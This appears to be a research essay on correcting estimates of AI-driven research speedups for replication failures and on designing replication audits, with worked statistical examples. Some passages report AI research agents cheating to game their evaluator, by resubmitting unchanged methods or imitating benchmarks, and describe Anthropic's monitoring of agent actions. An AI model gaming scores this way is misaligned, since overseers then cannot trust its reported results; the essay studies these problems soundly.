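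When a field publishes findings faster than it can check them, the queue grows and new findings wait longer. Suppose a field publishes 20 findings a month and can check 10. After a year, 120 are waiting, and a new finding joining the queue will wait 12 months. If AI doubles production to 40 a month and checking stays the same, the backlog after a year is 360 and the wait is 36 months. If AI also triples checking to 30 a month, the backlog is again 120, but the wait is only four months.

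In practice, replicators choose the findings that interest them rather than taking them in order, so overproduction may not lengthen the wait for a famous result. It would mainly add to the findings that nobody ever tests. The average wait for tested findings could even fall while the untested share grew, which is another reason not to judge the field by completed replications alone.

Findings about closed models are harder to replicate. Templeton and colleagues found their Golden Gate Bridge feature in a commercial Claude model whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. An outside team can only look for a similar feature in an open model. A direct test has to wait until the company grants access or runs the test itself, and a test run by the company is less independent.

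*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies how such limits affect audits, including one that uses probes to detect lies. The information available to each probe depends on how much access the auditor has. All four language models in that part of the study have open weights, but data were still limited. The researchers wanted to test the probes on three more kinds of lie, but only one model had data for all three.

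## Correcting a speedup estimate before the replications arrive

A speedup estimate can be useful before most of the replications have arrived if it allows for failures that haven't been reported yet. Otherwise, unreliable AI-assisted findings can look more reliable than the older, unaided findings they are compared with.

### The formula and its bounds

Let *S* be the raw speedup, *h*ₐ the holding rate of AI-assisted findings and *h*ᵤ the holding rate of unaided ones. In the same number of hours, a team with AI help produces *S* times as many findings, of which a share *h*ₐ hold up. The quality-adjusted speedup is therefore

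*Q* = *S* × *h*ₐ / *h*ᵤ

AI help increases the number of sound findings if *Q* is above 1, or equivalently if *h*ₐ is above *h*ᵤ/*S*. If the raw speedup is 3 and 70% of unaided findings hold, the break-even *h*ₐ is 23%. Three quarters of the AI-assisted findings could be false, and the team would still produce slightly more true ones than before. This threshold is low because it ignores the harm false findings do.

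If nobody knows anything about *h*ₐ, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so *Q* could be anything from 0 to *S*/*h*ᵤ, which is 4.3 here. Completed tests narrow the range. Suppose that, of 300 AI-assisted findings, 30 have passed a good replication and 36 have failed one. Then *h*ₐ is at least 10% and at most 88%, and *Q* is between 0.43 and 3.8. If the unaided rate is also uncertain, with 40 of 100 findings confirmed and 24 refuted, the range for *Q* widens to between 0.39 and 6.6.

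These bounds assume only that the completed tests gave correct results, but they are too wide to support many conclusions. Narrowing them requires an assumption about the findings that have not yet been tested.

### Comparing old findings with new ones

Counting every finding as sound until somebody refutes it can overstate the speedup from AI. Suppose researchers once produced 100 findings without AI, and recently produced 300 with AI in the same number of hours, a raw speedup of 3. If 30 of the unaided findings and 180 of the AI-assisted ones eventually fail to replicate, 70 and 120 sound findings remain, so the true quality-adjusted speedup is 120/70, or about 1.71.

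Nobody can see those totals yet. The unaided findings have been public for years, and replicators have already reported 80% of their failures, which is 24. The AI-assisted findings are new, and only 20% of their failures have surfaced, which is 36. Someone who counts every unrefuted finding as sound gets

(300 − 36) / (100 − 24) = 264/76 = 3.47

The failure rate doubled from 30% to 60% with AI assistance, so the corrected speedup should be lower than the raw one, but this estimate is higher. The reported failure rates are in the wrong order, at 24% for the unaided findings and 12% for the AI-assisted ones, because the unaided findings are older and more of their failures have been reported. If the researchers repeat the calculation every few months, the estimate will fall towards 1.71, and AI assistance will seem to be getting worse even though it hasn't changed.

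The correction is to divide each group's reported failures by its surfaced share, which has to come from data on how long failures take to appear. For the unaided findings, 24/0.8 gives 30 failures, and for the AI-assisted ones, 36/0.2 gives 180. With *N* for the number of findings, *F* for reported failures and *s* for the surfaced share, the corrected estimate for equal researcher time is

*Q* = (*N*ₐ − *F*ₐ/*s*ₐ) / (*N*ᵤ − *F*ᵤ/*s*ᵤ)

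which restores 120/70.

Another approach is to compare the groups at the same age. Suppose replicators had reported 6 failures among the unaided findings when those findings were as old as the AI-assisted ones are now. Subtracting each group's failures at that age gives 264/94, or 2.81. This is below 3 but still far too high, because most of the failures in both groups are missing from the count.

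The failure rates at that age are more useful. They are 12% for the AI-assisted findings and 6% for the older group, which correctly implies that the AI-assisted findings fail twice as often. If the older group's eventual failure rate is 30%, the newer group's should be about 60%, and *Q* is again 1.71. This works only if failures surface at the same speed in both groups. AI checkers that find broken code within days would reveal the newer group's failures sooner and make it look worse than it is. If there were too many new findings for anyone to test promptly, the newer group would look better than it is.

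### If the surfaced share is wrong

The corrected estimate is very sensitive to the surfaced share of the newer group. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| Assumed surfaced share, AI-assisted | Estimated eventual failures | Estimated *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 300 | 0 |
| 15% | 240 | 0.86 |
| 20% (true value) | 180 | 1.71 |
| 25% | 144 | 2.23 |
| 40% | 90 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 45 | 3.64 |

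A share below 12% is impossible because it would imply more failures than findings. Assuming 15% instead of 20% changes the conclusion from a substantial gain to a loss. An equal error in the other direction distorts the estimate less, but still adds about half a point. The last row applies the older group's share to the newer group, which hardly corrects the estimate.

Mistakes in the share assumed for the older, unaided findings matter less. If that share were 60% instead of 80%, *Q* would be 2.0, and if it were 100%, *Q* would be 1.58.

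Chance also makes the corrected estimate uncertain, even when the share is right. If each of the 180 eventual failures had an independent 20% chance of having surfaced by now, the number reported would usually be between 26 and 46. Dividing by 0.2 then gives estimates of *Q* from about 2.4 down to 1.0. A single corrected number is therefore misleading when few failures have surfaced. It is better to give *Q* for the lowest and highest plausible surfaced shares, even if the range includes 1.

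### AI help that improves findings

The formula does not require AI-assisted findings to be worse. Suppose that only 60 of the 300 will fail, because the AI system runs the extra seeds, null models and control tasks that researchers short of time tend to skip. Then *Q* is 240/70, or 3.43, and the raw speedup of 3 understates the benefit. Age bias would still inflate the uncorrected figure, which would be 288/76, or 3.79, with 20% of the AI-assisted failures surfaced.

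Researchers can also use the time they save to improve quality. A team might use AI to produce 150 findings instead of 300, test each one more thoroughly before publishing, and end up with 15 failures. Its raw speedup is only 1.5, but its quality-adjusted speedup is 135/70, or 1.93, compared with 1.71 for the team that published 300. A funder who ranked the two teams by raw speedup would favor the one with the lower quality-adjusted speedup.

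### Checking time and wasted work

So far the calculation has counted only the time spent producing findings. Suppose each group of findings in the original example took 1,000 hours to produce, and a researcher then spends *c* hours checking each one. The total time is 1,000 + 100*c* hours without AI and 1,000 + 300*c* hours with it. At two hours per check, AI increases the number of sound findings per hour by a factor of 1.29 rather than 1.71. At five hours, the factor is 1.03. Above about 5.6 hours, the AI-assisted work produces fewer sound findings per hour than the unaided work.

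As checking takes up more of the total time, the speedup approaches the ratio of the two holding rates, 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Producing findings faster no longer helps at that point, because nearly all the time goes into checking them. This is a form of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that does not get faster limits the overall speedup. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* applies the law to Anthropic's code-review bottleneck. AI checkers can reduce *c*, but *c* still includes the time people spend reading the checkers' reports.

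If nobody checks the findings, other researchers lose time on the false ones. Suppose each false finding wastes *d* hours of later work before someone refutes it. The total hours are then 1,000 + 30*d* and 1,000 + 180*d*. At 20 hours per false finding, about half a week of one person's follow-up project, the speedup falls to 0.60. The average could be much lower, because many false findings attract no follow-up. But a famous false finding can waste months of work for several teams, and more people build on it the longer replication takes.

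Hours are a poor measure of some of these losses. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if AI systems do the research meant to ensure their successors are safe, the results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents spot. Developers could then become confident in an unsafe system. One such error could outweigh all the time saved. Findings that support a safety decision should therefore have their own failure estimate, because the average over all findings could hide a serious problem with the few that matter most.

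### Old verdicts and new models

Even a perfect estimate of the holding rate applies only to the AI systems that produced the findings. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year lag and about 16-fold during the 483-day lag before Heap and colleagues' random-network results.

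The pace of progress has also increased. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. An investigation of Anthropic by METR found a further increase. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved on a similar index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. At Anthropic, at least, a one-year lag therefore now covers about two years of progress at the old pace.

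A model that can complete longer tasks does not necessarily produce more reliable findings. It may make fewer coding mistakes but attempt more ambitious studies, in which errors are harder to see. Adjusting last year's holding rate up or down for a newer model would be guesswork. It is more honest to name the model in the estimate, as in "findings produced with this model held up 40% of the time", and to say that the rate for newer models is unknown.

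Failures such as broken code tend to surface early, so researchers can get some more recent evidence by comparing how often each model generation's findings fail in the first month. A much lower failure rate for the new model is a good sign, but it gives little information about wrong explanations, which take longer to expose.

The problem is worse inside AI companies because staff use models unavailable to outsiders. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models, some of which finished training as late as September or October 2026. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including such models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outside replicator who tests findings from the newest public model may already be studying a system that Anthropic's researchers have stopped using.

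### What the trials measured

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known study of how AI tools affect experienced programmers. Developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). This corresponds to an *S* of about 0.84.

A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks (*S* of about 1.22) and new recruits took 4% less (about 1.04). Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR now considers the result an unreliable estimate of the true speedup, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without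 it.

These selection effects probably made the estimate too low. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes a similar habit of keeping back important or daunting tasks. The participant also warned against citing the result even three months later, because the tools were improving so fast. TFD (2026) reanalysed the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The higher figure fits the idea that the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most, although even 12% is modest.

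The trials measured hours per completed task and did not check the work later. Some developers told METR that their code quality, or how much they tested and documented, differed depending on whether they could use AI. METR does not report which way the difference went overall. Because tasks were randomly assigned, the assisted and unaided work comes from the same months, so counting bugs and reversed changes in both groups a year later would give a comparison free of the age bias in the invented example. As fewer people agree to work without AI, such a comparison will get harder, and researchers will have to rely more on old findings as their unaided group.

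### Surveys, code and automation scores

Surveys are an easier but less reliable way to correct the estimate. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4–2x for value, which suggests that respondents do not consider all the extra output equally valuable. This gap can't replace a holding rate, because respondents cannot know which of their recent results will fail to replicate. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured productivity.

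Companies can also measure how much code they produce. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used it to estimate that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025, which means setting *h*ₐ equal to *h*ᵤ. Kwa states this assumption and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Anyone with evidence about later defects could use a different ratio in his model.

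Anthropic introduced a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the index as a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Anthropic rated its work using internal records such as Slack messages. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February.

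A rise from 1% to 26% is large, but it is not a speedup. The index would give the same score to an agent that led ten sound studies and one that led ten worthless ones. It also does not measure how long people would have taken to do the same work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that relying on AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

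The same publication includes monitoring statistics, but these do not measure the quality of the research. Anthropic's software screens every action its research agents take and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and sends about 50 a week to people. Both systems look for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour, so an agent that honestly ran the wrong control experiment would not trigger them. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its metrics, which should make the index more trustworthy, but the index would still not measure whether findings hold.

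### Measuring results instead of output

METR's investigation of Anthropic used a better kind of evidence, which was how fast the company's models improved. A false research result generally does nothing to improve a model, so this measure already includes much of the quality adjustment. Employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive, but the models improved only 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

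The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't directly show how much of the work was bad. Individual productivity can rise much faster than a company's progress if experiments still have to wait for computing power, and the newest internal model was available for only part of the period. The 1.9 figure also includes causes other than AI, although METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Still, anyone who took the employees' answer as the company's speedup would have overestimated it by a factor of about six.

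This assessment is itself hard to check. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify but defended them by saying the details could help others speed up too.

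Interpretability has no equivalent of a model's benchmark score, so a similar estimate for the field would need direct records of which results turned out to be wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and one of them is this kind of later quality check. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated outputs and record whether a person reviewed each one, what defects were found, how serious they were and when they were found. It would then report the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery.

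Those two numbers are close to two of the correction's inputs. The time until discovery helps to estimate the surfaced share, and the defect rate helps to estimate *h*ₐ. Other metrics on the list could supply most of the remaining inputs. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would give *S*, and time-tracking software would show how many hours researchers spend reviewing AI output.

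Chan and colleagues propose recording defects only for AI-generated work, which leaves *h*ᵤ unknown. Without the same records for unaided work, a company could learn that 20% of its AI-generated analyses have defects and still not know whether that is better or worse than before. Applying the same checks to both would not be quite enough. Chan and colleagues point out that existing review may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, and the surfaced shares would then differ even for work of the same age.

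Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this metric as low to moderate. Bugs in code are fairly easy to define, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and such defects may be found only long after publication. They propose the metric but report no results for it, and none of the trials, surveys or indices above includes anything like it.

### Tasks with an immediate score

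Some research arguably needs no correction for age. If a valid score reveals every failure on the day a result appears, the surfaced share is 100% in both groups. In the invented example, researchers would see all 30 failures in one group and all 180 in the other, and could calculate the speedup of 1.71 without waiting for replications.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come close to this situation. Their automated researchers, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train undesirable behaviour such as deception or sycophancy out of small language models. The agents worked on one of ten behaviours at a time. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and got a score from a separate evaluator. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated

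share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and then took the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another would score 40%. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Several further checks followed straight away. For all ten behaviours, the top method outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in conversations of several turns. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of work is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than a person's impression, determine whether a method works.

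They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed one, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison can't be used to estimate a speedup, because the researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It does not undermine the argument about immediate scores, because retesting the winner on fresh data removes the bias within hours.

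The more important condition is that the score is valid. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so an immediate score was not enough by itself. They also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or imitating the benchmark in the training data. Their many safeguards dealt with the problems they detected, but we cannot tell from an immediate score whether the improvements would survive further training or months of ordinary use.

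Several immediate scores in interpretability have been poor guides to the claims they were meant to support. Explanation scores for SAE features, for example, were available within minutes but were also high for random networks. Using such a score to set the surfaced share to 100% would be worse than having no score, because it would remove the correction without finding the failures.

Some interpretability claims do meet the condition. "This probe detects harmful requests in this dataset with 90% accuracy" can be checked with just good held-out data, and "adding this direction makes the model refuse more often" with just a reliable count of refusals. A speedup estimate can count such claims as soon as their scores are in and apply the correction to the rest. But the claims people care about most usually go further, to what the probe has detected or why the direction works. The same distinction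 applies to the automated researchers, which wrote a short paper explaining the mechanism behind each method before seeing its score. A high score shows that the method worked, but the proposed mechanism could still be wrong, and checking it would take the kind of slow replication that the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

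## Planning a replication audit

An organisation that produces many findings can run its own audit instead of waiting for outside critics, by drawing some findings at random and paying people to replicate them. Every finding in the sample is then tested, whether or not anyone finds it interesting. If AI-assisted and unaided findings are tested at the same age, nobody has to guess what share of each group's failures has been discovered.

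### The register and the draw

Teams should enter each finding in a register on the day they make it. The entry should state the exact claim, the threshold it must meet, which AI model helped and how, and where to find a frozen copy of the code and data. If teams wait until publication, they will already have dropped some findings, perhaps more from one group than the other. They also need to record AI help as it happens. Chan and colleagues point out that most outputs will mix human and AI work, and that the two are hard to separate later.

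The frozen copy gives auditors the original materials, which are often missing when someone tries to check a published result. SCORE, a large US-funded programme, tested the credibility of social and behavioural research published from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Re-running the analysis gave at least approximately the original result for 91% of the papers that shared both data and code, but for only 38% of those whose data had to be rebuilt from public sources.

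The auditor should draw the sample after the register closes for the period, so that teams cannot polish only the findings they expect to be tested. Drawing separately from claims about probes, features and circuits stops the sample of either AI-assisted or unassisted findings from containing mostly easy claims. The two groups still won't be fully comparable, because researchers may use AI for different kinds of work. Randomly assigning projects to use AI or not would fix this, if researchers agreed to it.

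Replicators should not know which findings are AI-assisted, since they may look harder for faults in those. An editor can rewrite every claim in the same format and remove comments and logs that reveal whether AI was used. After the verdict, anyone investigating why a replication failed can consult the logs. At the end, replicators should guess whether each finding was AI-assisted. With 84 findings, 52 or more correct guesses would suggest that the concealment failed.

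Even a well-designed audit can end up with a sample that is no longer random. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications from the SCORE programme, which randomly selected 1,500 eligible papers. Teams then took on the papers they had the skills and money to replicate, starting on 198 and finishing 164. Psychology made up 24.6% of the eligible papers but 35.4% of the finished ones. SCORE began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026, which would be far too slow for judging an AI model.

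An organisation can avoid most of this by setting aside the money before the draw, assigning replicators instead of asking for volunteers, and fixing a deadline for each finding. It should still count the findings that miss the deadline. If 20 of 42 findings fail, 14 hold and 8 remain unfinished, the failure rate is between 48% and 67%. Leaving out the unfinished ones gives 59%, which is right only if findings that are hard to replicate fail as often as the rest.

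The auditor also has to decide in advance how to reach a verdict, because the rule can change the result. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the measure. The rule also matters when AI does the checking. Bai and colleagues failed an item if any of three runs failed it, but a majority vote would have passed more items and agreed with people more often (89.4% of the time). The organisation should publish every result, including dull confirmations and inconclusive attempts, in a public register so that outsiders can see which results are missing.

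### How many findings to test

The required sample depends mostly on the size of the difference the audit has to detect. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with an average of *p̄*, the usual formula for the number of findings in each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table assumes that 30% of unaided findings fail. Its last column uses 2.2 hours per check, the average for the human evaluators in Bai and colleagues' study.

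| Failure rate of AI-assisted findings | Findings per group | Hours for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 185 |
| 50% | 93 | 409 |
| 45% | 163 | 717 |
| 40% | 356 | 1,566 |

One person could therefore detect a doubling of the failure rate in about five weeks, but detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take most of a year. The 185-hour estimate is probably a little low because human-written work took longer to check. At 3.35 hours per human-written project and 2.3 hours per open-ended agent study, the total is 237 hours.

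Errors in the checks further increase the number of findings the audit needs. If a check misses half of all failures, the true failure rates of 60% and 30% will look like 30% and 15%, and the audit will need 121 findings per group instead of 42.

Findings from the same project also tend to replicate or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of findings from different projects. If the audit takes three findings from each project and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, it needs twice as many findings as it would if each came from a different project. The simplest solution is to draw one finding per project. Tyner and colleagues, who tested several claims from some papers, found that 55.1% of claims replicated, but the rate was only 49.3% when each paper counted once.

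Each replication also needs a large enough sample. The median effect in Tyner and colleagues' study fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 125 observations, and detecting 0.10 takes about 780. A replicator who bases the sample size on the published effect could easily miss a real but smaller one. Collecting the larger sample is easy when each observation is just another prompt.

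### Quick checks and full replications

A full replication takes much longer than a 2.2-hour check, mainly because the replicator has to write new code, design a test of the main rival explanation and trace any disagreement to its cause. If each replication takes 40 hours, which is a guess, replicating 84 findings would take 3,360 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

Two-stage sampling reduces the cost by giving every finding a quick check and only some of them a full replication. Suppose that 210 of 300 AI-assisted findings pass the quick check and 90 fail it. The auditor randomly chooses 30 from each group for full replication, and 15 of the passers and 3 of the failers hold. The estimated holding rate is

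(210/300) × (15/30) + (90/300) × (3/30) = 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38

The quick check alone would have given an estimate of 0.70. Pooling the 60 replications would give 18/60, or 0.30, which is too low because findings that failed the quick check make up half of the replication sample but only 30% of all findings.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of replications. The approximate standard error is

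√(0.7² × 0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.3² × 0.1 × 0.9/30) = 0.066

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.51. With a raw speedup of 3 and an unaided holding rate known to be 70%, the quality-adjusted speedup is 1.6, with a range from 1.1 to 2.2. Uncertainty about the unaided rate would widen this range, but it is already much narrower than the bounds that assume nothing about untested findings.

Replicating 48 passers and 12 failers would narrow the interval to about 0.27–0.49, making better use of 60 replications than an equal split, because passers are more numerous and their outcomes are harder to predict. Drawing 60 findings at random with no quick check would give about 0.26–0.50, which is also slightly better than the equal split. If people did the 300 quick checks at 2.2 hours each, the checks would take 660 hours, and an equal split would then give a less precise estimate than random sampling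 without them.

Quick checks are worthwhile if they take very little effort, if the organisation wants to catch broken code anyway, or if they predict the final verdict well. Suppose instead that half of the 300 findings pass the quick check, and that 72% of those that pass and 4% of those that fail hold up in full replication. The overall rate is still 0.38, but a purely random sample would now need about 100 full replications to estimate it as precisely as 30 from each group would.

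### When a quick check can replace replication

Auditors may want to replicate one batch of findings, learn how well the quick check predicts the replication verdict, and then use only the quick check. Medical researchers face a similar choice when the outcome they care about takes years to observe. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* tested whether the state of cancer patients after two or three years could stand in for survival at five years. An early outcome used this way is called a surrogate endpoint.

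A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the final outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the surrogate should capture all of the treatment's effect on the true outcome. Patients with the same surrogate result should then have the same prospects whichever treatment they received. In an audit, AI assistance takes the place of the treatment, and the criterion becomes

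P(holds | check result, AI-assisted) = P(holds | check result, unaided)

Suppose that 80% of unaided findings pass the quick check, and that 80% of the passers and 30% of the failers hold, giving a holding rate of 0.70. Someone who applied these rates to the 300 AI-assisted findings, of which 70% passed, would estimate

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

The full replications gave 0.38, because only half of the AI-assisted findings that passed the quick check replicated. The shortcut would give a quality-adjusted speedup of 2.8 instead of 1.6. The quick check predicts the verdict within each group but misleads when used to compare the groups. This could easily happen if agents write tidy code that passes the check but often explain their results incorrectly.

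Showing that a surrogate meets the criterion is difficult. One common method appears in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of whether multiple sclerosis patients' relapses in the first year can stand in for disability after two years. The method requires the treatment's effect on disability to become statistically insignificant after adjusting for relapses. A small study can pass this test just because it has too little data to detect a remaining effect. If 8 of 10 unaided findings that passed the check later replicated, and 5 of 10 AI-assisted ones did, the difference would not be significant, even though the underlying rates could well be 80% and 50%.

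*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Two-stage sampling does not have to meet it, because the auditor measures, separately for each group, how often findings that pass the first check hold up and how often those that fail it do. The requirement matters only when the organisation wants to skip the full replications.

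The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility in social science were only weakly related to one another, which makes a broadly applicable substitute for replication unlikely. People's forecasts of whether a claim would replicate were right 76–78% of the time on the best-performing measures, but none of three automated methods was consistently effective. Expert forecasts might therefore be a useful quick check, although experts may do worse on claims about neural networks.

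A surrogate that works for one AI model needs to be tested again for the next. The new model may make different mistakes, or its developers may have trained it on tasks that resemble the checklist. Either way, more findings could pass without more of them being true. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of passing findings that hold up takes about 39 full replications per model generation. Until these are finished, any estimate for the new model assumes that passing the checklist predicts replication as well as it did for the old one.

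### Reporting by vintage

Statistical offices publish a first estimate of GDP before all the data have arrived, then revise it as more come in. Economists call each dated edition a vintage. An organisation could likewise publish an early estimate of its holding rate and revise it as replication results arrive, with a separate series for each AI model. The table continues the invented example and treats the raw speedup of 3 and the unaided holding rate of 70% as known.

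| Edition | New evidence | Holding rate | Quality-adjusted speedup | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 300 quick checks | 0.65 | 2.8 | Passers and failers hold as often as unaided ones |
| Month 6 | 60 full replications | 0.38 (0.25–0.51) | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | The replications gave correct verdicts |
| Month 18 | A critic shows that a null model explains 4 of the 15 passers that held | 0.29 (0.16–0.41) | 1.2 (0.7–1.8) | The same flaw does not affect unaided findings |

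The first estimate has no interval because its main uncertainty is whether the assumption is true, and more quick checks would not resolve that. It would be better to publish the estimate with results under less favourable assumptions. For instance, if only 50% of the AI-assisted findings that passed the quick check held up, and 10% of those that failed it, the speedup would be 1.6.

Old editions should stay public so that someone who made a decision in month 1 can see the estimate from that time, and readers can learn how large the revisions usually are. If the first estimates for three earlier models all fell by about 40%, readers should not take the fourth at face value. The unaided series needs the same revisions, because a flaw that a critic finds in month 18 may affect both groups.

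### What can go wrong

Famous findings are a poor sample for an audit meant to estimate a general rate. *Position* audited how ten interpretability papers state their assumptions, and its list included the IOI paper and Anthropic's two best-known SAE papers. Such a list is reasonable for showing that a problem exists in prominent work, but its holding rate would be weak evidence about ordinary findings.

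An organisation may still want to test every famous or safety-critical finding, and it can do so if it weights the results. Suppose it tests all 10 famous findings in a register of 300 and a random 29 of the other 290, so each of the 29 represents 10 findings. If 8 famous and 10 ordinary findings replicate, the estimated replication rate for the register is (8 + 100)/300, or 36%. The unweighted rate is 18/39, or 46%.

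Teams that know about the audit may also make safer claims. A team might register "this probe scores 84% on this dataset", which will nearly always pass, instead of "the model represents whether a city is on the coast", which may not. If a team narrows its claim after seeing the replication, the auditor can judge the registered wording and record that the finding holds more narrowly. Narrowing before registration is harder to deal with, because it raises the holding rate without improving the research. A team could even split one ambitious claim into five trivial ones, which would also raise its raw speedup. Someone outside the team should therefore rate how much each claim would explain if true, and the report should give separate holding rates for modest and ambitious claims.

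Setting a target for the holding rate would make this worse. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the optimal rate, since exploratory research should take risks and will produce many false leads. A team with a low rate may be doing valuable work if it presents its findings as tentative.

Refutations attract extra attention, which gives replicators who want it a reason to stop debugging once the original result fails to appear. Replicators who are colleagues of the original team may have the opposite bias. Replicators should receive the same pay and credit whatever they find, and the original team should be able to point out errors in the plan before the work begins. SCORE invited original authors to review its replication plans for this purpose.

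The auditor can also measure the replicators' errors by including some findings with known answers, such as circuits in networks compiled from a program. Suppose that replicators wrongly reject 20% of the true findings and wrongly accept 10% of the false ones. If 59% of the audited findings pass, the corrected holding rate is

(0.59 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.70

This correction assumes that replicators make errors as often on real findings as on planted ones. They will probably make more on real findings, because a planted finding has to be simple enough that someone already knows the correct answer.
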